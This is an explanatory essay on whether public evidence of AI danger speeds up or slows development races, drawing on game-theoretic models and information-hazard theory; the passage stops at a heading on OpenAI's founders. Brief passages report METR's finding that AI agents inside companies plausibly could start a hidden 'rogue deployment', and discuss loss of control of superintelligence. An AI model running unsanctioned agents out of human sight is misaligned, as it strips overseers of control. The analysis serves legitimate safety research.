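# When public evidence of AI danger speeds up development races

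## What a development race is and what it means for a warning to backfire

A development race in artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest between companies or states to develop advanced AI first, in which going faster can reduce safety. Public evidence of danger can push developers to go faster than they would have without it, in which case the warning has backfired. Most people expect such evidence to slow the race, since rivals who learn that their product could destroy them have a reason to build it more slowly.

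### The racers and the prize

Only a few companies lead AI development. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models in turn held the top score. OpenAI built ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Chinese developers are close behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157, a level the leading American companies had passed by early March. The United States and China race mostly through their companies, though armed forces add pressure too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how rivalry could drive states towards autonomous weapons and companies towards putting profit before safety, "despite this being in no one's best interest".

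The prize in such a race is what a developer gains by finishing first rather than second. Part of that is revenue, which companies can spend on computing power for the next model. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. The more speculative part is a decisive capability, which would give the first developer to reach it a lasting advantage over all rivals. The usual candidate is AI that improves AI, because a lead in that could widen by itself.

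Faster development can reduce safety because safety work takes time. Testers need a finished model, and researchers need longer still to find out why it misbehaves. A developer's added risk is the extra chance of catastrophe that its own speed creates. People disagree about how large this risk is. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts records one view that safety work goes best just before the dangerous system exists, so delay before then gains little.

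The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, offers one explanation for why developers who accept that speed is dangerous would still hurry. Two developers, A and B, each choose between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (increasing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up). The payoffs below are invented. Higher is better, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B paces | B races |
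|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by pacing. This can happen even if neither is reckless or misinformed.

AI developers may not face these payoffs. Grace argued in Time in 2023 that somebody can win a classic arms race, whereas in AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". If so, no developer would get the payoff of 4 in the table. Uncontrolled AI would then be a shared hazard, a catastrophe that harms every developer, whoever causes it.

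### Warnings, and the test for a backfire

A warning is any public evidence of AI danger. Some warnings come from incidents, such as a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how AI agents had behaved in that incident. Other warnings come from tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to design toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

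A warning can also come from an insider's statement or an expert report. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. METR concluded in its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

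Many warnings carry news of capability along with news of danger. The chemical result is alarming because the system was good at chemistry.

A warning backfires when developers go faster than they would have gone without it, which is not always the same as going faster than before. Suppose a developer's models have been gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and better tools are about to raise the rate to 20. Then a warning arrives. If the developer goes on to gain 20 points a year, the warning changed nothing. If it gains 17, the warning slowed it, even though it is moving faster than before. The warning backfired only if the rate rises above 20. A warning can also backfire while a developer is slowing down. If a chip shortage would have cut the rate to 8, but the developer manages 10 because the warning frightened it into extra effort, the warning backfired.

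A warning can slow a race, speed it up or have no effect on it, but comparing the race's pace before and after the warning cannot show which happened. The comparison is biased towards finding a speed-up, because alarming incidents and test results tend to come from models that have just become more capable, which is also when progress is fastest. A race that was already accelerating then looks as if the warning sped it up.

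OpenAI's figures show how easily a warning could be blamed for a speedup that began before it. In November 2026 the company published a measure of how well its models predict unseen code before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The speedup began before METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which came out between March and June, and seven months before the public alarm of September 2026. Anyone who compared 2025 with the summer of 2026 would see much faster progress at OpenAI after the report and might blame the report for it.

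News coverage invites the same mistake. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) correctly reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive called for restraint. The speed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts that share below half after accounting for growth in the computing power used for experiments. Neither explanation requires a warning to have sped up development, though neither rules it out.

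Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, so it has to be inferred. The simplest method is to extend the earlier trend, but OpenAI's sevenfold break shows how badly this can fail. A better method is to compare developers who took a warning seriously with others who ignored it, provided the two groups were on similar courses beforehand. Even better evidence would be a dated decision in which a developer brought a training run forward and gave the warning as its reason.

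### What "faster" can mean

Any such test needs a measure of speed, and the available ones disagree.

Release dates are public and easy to count, but they are an imperfect measure of a race's speed. Calculated from the dates in Epoch AI's table, the average gap between record-setting models was 65 days over the six gaps up to October 2025 and 41 days over the next six. The race may be speeding up, but a count of releases treats small and large advances as equal. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5's record by 0.3 points, and Gemini 3 Pro then beat GPT-5 Pro's by nearly 3. A company can also split one advance into several releases, or not release a finished model at all.

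Capability indices measure what models can do, regardless of how companies present them. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI cautions, however, that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Tests also become less useful over time. About 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, contain errors, so, as Understanding AI explains, a model can hardly score above 93% legitimately, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

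Even a careful evaluator's results depend a good deal on the choice of tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't rely on worn-out exams. It shows how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. This omission is large: Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly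 equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of obvious progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could also game the measure.

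Investment in computing power shows intent, sometimes long before any model appears, but it does not show what the machines are for or how well the developer uses them. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so an observer who watched only that figure would have missed it. Tadepalli's argument concerns a different pool, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. In the model Tadepalli adopts, software progress is proportional to

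labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. Doubling research compute alone then raises the rate of progress by about 37%.

Safety testing time is the measure closest to what makes racing dangerous. A developer that cuts testing from two months to two weeks after a warning has increased the risk it adds, even if its models improve no faster. This measure is imperfect, though, because better tools may shorten testing, and long testing may still be careless. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how it divides its computing power. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's acceleration, saying the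 information could speed up other developers.

### True information that does harm

Anthropic's reason for the redactions belongs to a line of thought that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm, or enables someone to cause it. He set aside false information, which can also do harm. A false alarm about AI, for example, could certainly backfire.

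Bostrom classified information hazards by their effect, from stronger enemies to markets and social norms that stop working, and by how the information is conveyed. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea alone can be enough for a capable reader, and showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. In an attention hazard, drawing attention to a dangerous possibility raises the risk even though the facts are already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has many possibilities to search through, and a defender who constantly talks about viral attacks narrows that search. Suppression is not a reliable remedy, because it can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom describes as rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

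The recognition hazard is one of two further entries that bear on races. It depends on the difference between what everyone knows and common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Bostrom's example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. Both know, and each may know that the other knows, but they can carry on as if nothing had happened until somebody acknowledges it. The heads of rival AI companies can be in a similar position, each privately worried and unsure whether the others would admit to the same worry. After a public warning, they can no longer carry on as if nothing were wrong. That helps them if they want to slow down together, because each can now expect the others to see the reason for it. But each also knows that their rivals have heard how powerful the technology has become.

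When the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can benefit both, because a player who defects loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. But if both know which round is last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. Since they expect this, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. In a development race, evidence that a decisive capability is near is also evidence that few rounds remain.

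Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but does not try to judge how common or serious they are. It also does not supply a theory of races, which requires asking how a rival developer would respond to the warning. There are four main possibilities. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals may conclude that it must build first, like the person in Grace's *Time* article who sprints across thin ice because they believe Bob would sprint less carefully. A developer may expect the warning to bring regulation and hurry to act before the rules take effect (an announcement effect). It may take the warning as news that a decisive capability is within reach and pursue it. Or it may fall into rational fatalism, taking more risk when danger looks higher because one more risky act seems to change little.

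## Why evidence of danger should slow a race, and where that reasoning can fail

A developer deciding whether to race weighs what it could win against what it could lose. If the possible loss keeps growing, it should eventually outweigh the possible win. But holding back avoids only the risk that the developer itself would add. Its rivals still create risk, and evidence about that risk may give the developer no reason to slow down.

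### A simple rule for when to race

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. It compares racing with holding back for a developer that has one rival. The gain from racing is

(p1 − p0) × [(1 − a)V − (1 − b)v] − p1 × h × V

| Symbol | Meaning | Before the alarm | After a shared alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Chance of winning if the developer races | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| p0 | Chance of winning if it holds back | 0.4 | 0.4 |
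| V | Value to it of its own win | 100 | 100 |
| v | Value to it of the rival's win | 60 | 60 |
| a | Risk of catastrophe after its own win, if it held back | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| b | Risk of catastrophe after the rival's win | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| h | Added risk if it races and wins | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| | **Gain from racing** | **+4.6** | **−3.4** |

The term before the minus sign is the gain from racing, which comes from a better chance that the developer wins instead of its rival. The term after it is the loss from racing. A catastrophe is valued at zero. Before the alarm, the gain is 0.2 × (95 − 57) = 7.6 and the loss is 0.6 × 0.05 × 100 = 3, so the developer races. After the alarm, the gain falls to 0.2 × (70 − 42) = 5.6 and the loss rises to 9, so the developer holds back.

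The alarm raised both the shared risk (a and b) and the added risk (h), but the added risk caused most of the fall in the gain from racing. If only the shared risk had risen to 0.3, the gain would have been 5.6 − 3 = 2.6, and the developer would still race. If only the added risk had risen to 0.15, the gain would have been 7.6 − 9 = −1.4, and it would hold back. With no added risk, the gain in this example is 8 × (1 − a), which is positive whenever the shared risk is below 1, so a developer would race even if it thought catastrophe was 90% likely whoever won.

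Shared risk matters indirectly, because it makes the prize worth less. It lowers the added risk that the developer will accept from 12.7% before the alarm to 9.3% after it, which is still high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that government officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

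Counting a catastrophe as zero favors racing, since most people would consider extinction far worse than getting nothing. If a catastrophe is worth −200 instead, the expected loss from racing before the alarm increases from 3 to 0.6 × 0.05 × 300 = 9, and the developer holds back without any alarm. But when a and b are equal, the severity of the catastrophe affects the calculation only as a multiplier of h, so if h is zero, the developer races however terrible the catastrophe would be.

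Each of the four ways a warning can backfire changes a different part of this rule. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival thinks b is higher than a, which makes a win by the rival look worse. A developer that expects regulation may believe it can never recover ground it gives up now, which lowers p0. News that a decisive capability is close widens the gap between V and v. A fatalistic developer sees a smaller h, because it thinks its own restraint would barely change the outcome.

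### Safety as something teams give up for speed

The rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, although the rival is making the same calculation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model in which competing teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e, which they call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

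Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But one time in n, where n is the number of teams, it would have won anyway, and now it wins with a less safe AI. The teams reach an equilibrium, in which none gains by changing its safety level alone, at

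s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, safety is one half and so is the chance of disaster. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams were half as hostile, they would take no risk at all.

A warning can enter this model through e, because e compares the loss from a rival's win with the loss from a disaster. Suppose two teams with e = 1 learn that a disaster would be twice as large a loss as they thought, while a rival's win would be no worse. Then e falls to 0.5, and a race with a 50% chance of disaster becomes safe. If the same warning also makes the rival's win look more frightening, e may not fall at all. (More information about one another's capabilities, as opposed to information about the danger, generally makes the teams less careful.)

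This model's assumptions favour the idea that danger restrains rivals. All of the risk comes from cutting corners and full safety removes it, so all of the danger counts as added risk in the decision rule.

### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from nearly the opposite assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. It turns out safe with probability π and is then worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The leader also pays an investment cost I, and the follower gets a share S of the value if all goes well. Their payoffs are

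Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not depend on D.

As an invented example, suppose I is 10, π is one half and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following once V passes 20, whether D is 100 or 1,000. But if D is 100, leading has a positive expected value only once V passes 120. Between 20 and 120, each state would deploy first despite expecting to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 raises its upper limit to 220. Tan concludes that "warning shots", AI disasters short of an existential one, would fail to slow the race.

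The equations support a narrower conclusion than that. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but the model compares leading and following at a single moment, with the same π for whoever deploys. A state that lets its rival go first therefore gains no safety by waiting. This is equivalent to setting h to zero in the decision rule, and the result follows from that. Evidence that a catastrophe is more likely, rather than more damaging, also affects the decision. If π falls from one half to one quarter, the value at which leading becomes attractive doubles from 20 to 40, because the winner collects the prize less often.

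In this basic version of the model, the states deploy at the same value of V however large D is. A warning about the size of the catastrophe therefore neither slows them nor makes them deploy sooner.

Companies can end up in a similar position. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases both the share of resources devoted to speed and the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

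In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Suppose a firm expects to lose 30 if it stays out while the others race, and 20 if it joins them. It joins because that reduces its expected loss, and no firm can avoid a loss entirely by its own choice. This is one explanation for why executives warn about AI and still spend billions building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely want industry-wide rules, because common limits would relieve the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety.

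The result depends on firms believing that arriving first is enormously valuable. The model also separates speed from danger, which often go together. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When only a few firms compete, extra resources can make the race faster and safer, because the firms can also put more into safety.

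### How much danger it takes to make pacing possible

If holding back reduces the danger, enough danger can restrain rivals even when each cares only about itself. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that safety line, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Two firms level on the line can pace by both moving at speed g.

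A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A racing firm adds g more units of capability per unit of time than a pacing one. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 than if both pace. If one firm switches from pacing to racing and its rival's speed does not change, its profit grows faster by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two numbers. The hazard in the table is the chance of disaster per unit of time, expressed as a constant rate that would make racing equally costly.

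| Hazard from racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

Below 0.5, even two firms racing side by side gain more from growth than they lose from danger, so either would abandon an arrangement to pace forever. Above 1, the danger outweighs what a firm on the safety line loses by slowing down alone, and a leader would pace for a while even against a rival that never slows.

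When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, each firm's best choice depends on what the other does. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms would each get a higher payoff by pacing together (0.40) than by racing (about 0.34). But Fudenberg and Koh show that when a firm is slightly ahead of a rival determined to race, it gets 0.3448 by racing from the start and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. That difference of less than 2% is enough to keep both firms racing.

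In this model, evidence of a higher hazard never makes pacing harder to sustain. A warning that raises the hazard from 0.3 to 0.4 changes nothing, one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.7 makes pacing possible, and one that raises it to 1.1 rules out perpetual racing. A warning can therefore backfire only if it also reveals something other than a higher hazard.

Suppose an incident shows that safety research is advancing at 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the hazard is a constant rate, the dividing lines move up to 0.8 and 1.6, and a hazard of 0.7 no longer supports pacing. Suppose instead that the incident shows capability to be more profitable than expected, so that α is 3. The lines then move to 1 and 1.5, which again leaves only racing. An alarming demonstration of what a model can do could easily raise both the hazard and α.

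If capabilities are already far beyond the safety line, both firms race even under the strategy that would otherwise lead them to pace. They do so because existing models stay dangerous during a pause, and a long wait for safety research to catch up sacrifices too much growth. Evidence that AI has just crossed the line may therefore slow firms more than evidence that it crossed long ago.

In this model, firms know the hazard and see each other's capabilities immediately. In reality, companies use new AI models internally before releasing them. This lag lets a firm race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing survives any lag if the hazard is above the upper line, but in the middle range it survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could effectively shorten the lag.

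### Why a state might choose a moratorium

The same three-part pattern appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states deciding whether to stop work on superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically important work. If a state wins, its risk of losing control is zero if it paused and 15% if it raced. The harm from losing control, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

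In the model, C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be. When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is achievable, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

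If the states are twice as unsure what it takes to build superintelligence, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint improves a state's chances less. A convincing demonstration of dangerous capability raises C, but it could also push the thresholds back up by removing doubt that superintelligence is within reach.

A warning may also slow only one side. In one example, the leading state would win 88% of the time if both raced. Both race at C = 1, but at C = 2 the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, because it is unlikely to win any other way. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The total risk still falls, from 15% to about 6%, because the leader still usually wins and now does so safely.

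Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that opinion has changed and that governments have built institutions in response, but none of it shows that a state has slowed its own development. Their model also gives both states the same C, whereas real governments may interpret the same warning very differently.

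Tan tries to reconcile models of this kind with the suicide region. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation found that restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan argues that their model describes the choice before a race starts, whereas the suicide region arises once a race is under way. But the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* are already racing when they decide whether to pause, and they still hold back when the danger is great enough. The two sets of results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether waiting makes AI safer and whether rivals can respond to one another's restraint.

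### Why labs that fear a catastrophe still go so fast

Even when danger restrains rivals, they may slow much less than they would if they chose their pace together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large the difference could be by modeling three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

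| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs cannot win a prize by being faster | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule sets the share for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs race because each counts only its own share, a third, of the danger its speed creates, and because each hopes to take the commercial prize from its rivals. Fixing either problem alone cuts the share of computing power used for research from 50% to a few per cent or less, because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule,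 averaged over the two orders in which the problems can be removed. That figure falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan expresses the same point as the reduction in danger a lab requires before it accepts another month of delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept the month whenever it lowers the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the takeoff, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 offsets the wait for profits, 0.5 arises because the lab counts only a third of the danger, and 7.5 comes from the prize.

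Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the incentive to win so that racing labs spend exactly half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how far a common rule could lengthen an 18-month takeoff if the scenario were right, but it gives no independent reason to expect one.

Different warnings have opposite effects in this model. Evidence that AI is more dangerous at every stage raises the value of each month of delay, so the labs slow down. Evidence that safety research works less well can make them speed up. If safety research is three quarters as productive as the labs believed, they raise their research share from 50% to the 95% maximum, because a month of delay no longer reduces the danger enough for them to accept it. The chance of catastrophe is then 89%, compared with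 86% if they had kept their old speed. The labs also go to the maximum if they learn that takeoff will take 9 or 12 months instead of 18, provided the prize attracts them as strongly as before.

Good news can also speed up the labs. If safety research is 25% more productive than expected, the labs raise their research share to 61%, which cancels some of the benefit. These results come from a model in which each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so we can learn little from them about a lab that could slow down halfway.

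One lab's restraint helps only moderately. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% when the rule binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm's credible commitment to safety would lead competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, whether rivals respond at all to a small act of restraint depends on how large the prize is relative to what else they have at stake. Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it does not limit the speed of development.

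### Why it matters that a warning is public

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down as long as its rivals do too.

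That is a different problem from the prisoner's dilemma in the introduction, where a developer did better by racing whatever its rival did. Suppose both developers there learn that racing alone is dangerous enough to cut the payoff for it from 4 to 2:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, pacing is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 1 + q, so A should pace if q is above one half.

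This is why it matters that the evidence is public. If only A had seen it, A would know that B still expected 4 from racing alone. A would therefore expect B to race, and would race too. The evidence would have changed A's opinion of the danger but not what A did. If the evidence is common knowledge, A has some reason to expect B to pace.

But a public warning also prompts public reactions, and A will use them to guess what B will do. Suppose A and B are both pacing, each 60% confident that the other will keep pacing. A worrying test result comes out, and several politicians respond that the country must win at any cost. If each developer's confidence falls to 40%, both start racing, although both now think AI is more dangerous than before. In the middle range of hazards, where racing and pacing are both possible, this can happen even if nobody disputes the evidence.

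*Racing to Ruin* examines this kind of confidence in more detail. Two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and each additional step could bring disaster. If they see each other's decisions immediately, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit stops being worth the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. A warning that raises the estimated danger makes both firms stop earlier.

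The result changes if each firm suspects that the other might never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which stopping at once would be best for both. If each firm has little trust that the other would stop, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A public warning could therefore help if the rival visibly takes the danger seriously, or do harm if the rival dismisses it.

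Better monitoring does not always make up for missing trust. When a firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it can afford to wait and let the rival stop first. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster monitoring can make an early stop impossible, because both firms wait. Only when detection becomes faster still does the early stop return. (This concerns information about whether a rival has stopped; *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* deals with information about rivals' capabilities.)

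Outsiders can exploit the same dependence on expectations. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models two players who each choose to be hawkish or dovish without knowing the other's true preferences. An "extremist" sends both of them a public message. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoffs and proves nothing. If hawkishness on one side makes the other side want to be hawkish too, an extremist who wants conflict can make it more likely. The message sets off what an earlier version of the paper calls a "fear-spiral", and both players end up worse off.

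Their real-world example is the November 2008 attack on Mumbai, which came when Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* quotes their view that militants seemed to be deliberately inflaming the conflict.

The model offers little hope of talking rivals into restraint. When hawkishness breeds hawkishness, provocation works, but an extremist who wants peace cannot manipulate the players at all. A warning about AI has an advantage here if it comes with evidence that others can check, because they don't have to take the speaker's word for it. The commentary around the warning may have no such support. Someone who announces that a rival is bound to exploit the warning loses nothing by saying so, and could help to make it true.

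Some rivals instead back down when the other side is aggressive, for example because it would be too dangerous for both to race at once. In that case, Baliga and Sjöström find that a peace-loving extremist does have influence, but the extremist's public message makes one player more dovish and the other more hawkish. Among AI developers, the same warning would lead one to slow down and its rival to speed up to take advantage.

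Rivals can also fall into a race without any provocation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Distrust* (2012) models two groups that want to cooperate but sometimes mistake a friendly act for a hostile one. A single mistake can start a long period of distrust, partly because later members of each group cannot tell how the distrust began. AI companies could easily make such a mistake after a warning. If a company pauses work on its next model but releases one it finished months earlier, it looks from outside as if it ignored the warning.

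## The belief that the more responsible developer must build first

A developer can accept everything in a warning and still speed up if it believes most of the danger comes from its rivals. It reasons that advanced AI is dangerous, that someone will build it anyway, and that a more careful developer like itself should therefore build it first.

A warning is evidence that AI is dangerous, but not that someone will build it regardless. If the warning frightens some developers into stopping, it is evidence against that. It also seldom shows which developer is the most careful. The argument assumes that a careful developer who joins the race will win in place of a careless one, but it may only add another competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two teams that ran a 50% risk of disaster would run a 67% risk if a third team joined them. A careful newcomer therefore has to be careful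 enough to offset the pressure it puts on the other teams.

### How self-confidence turns a warning into speed

In the decision rule introduced earlier, the gain from racing was +4.6 before any alarm. Suppose a warning convinces a developer that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it wins and 50% if its rival wins, while the added risk from its own speed stays at 5%. The gain from racing is then

0.2 × (90 − 30) − 3 = +9

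or nearly twice what it was. The table compares this developer with one that takes the average, 30%, as the risk whoever wins.

| What the developer believes after the warning | Gain if added risk stays at 5% | Gain if added risk rises to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 30% whoever wins | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| The risk is 10% if it wins, 50% if the rival wins | +9 | +3 |

The warning backfires only in the +9 case. At +3 the developer still races, but has less reason to than before the warning. With these numbers, the warning strengthens the case for racing only if the developer thinks its own speed adds less than about 12% to the risk.

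The rival can make the same calculation. If each developer puts its own risk at 10% and the other's at 50%, one warning raises the gain from racing from +4.6 to +9 for both. They cannot both be right about who is more careful, and if the true risk is 30% for each, both are wrong. Each may then take the other's speeding up as a sign of recklessness. If that raises each one's estimate of the other's risk from 50% to 60%, the gain from racing rises again to +10.2.

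This is a form of security dilemma, the term in international relations for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the possibility alone of taking over the world with superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma between the United States and China.

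The loop should be weaker between bitter enemies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it counts as a total loss whether or not China keeps control. So the United States builds. A warning that superintelligence is hard to control would raise the 10% but not the 20%, because the United States already counts any Chinese superintelligence as a total loss. If the 10% rose above 20%, the United States would stop. Similarly, under the decision rule, the warning lowers the gain from racing from 16 to 15 for a developer that places no value on its rival's win. Learning that a rival is careless matters most to a developer that would otherwise have accepted the rival's success, as one American AI company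 might accept another's.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

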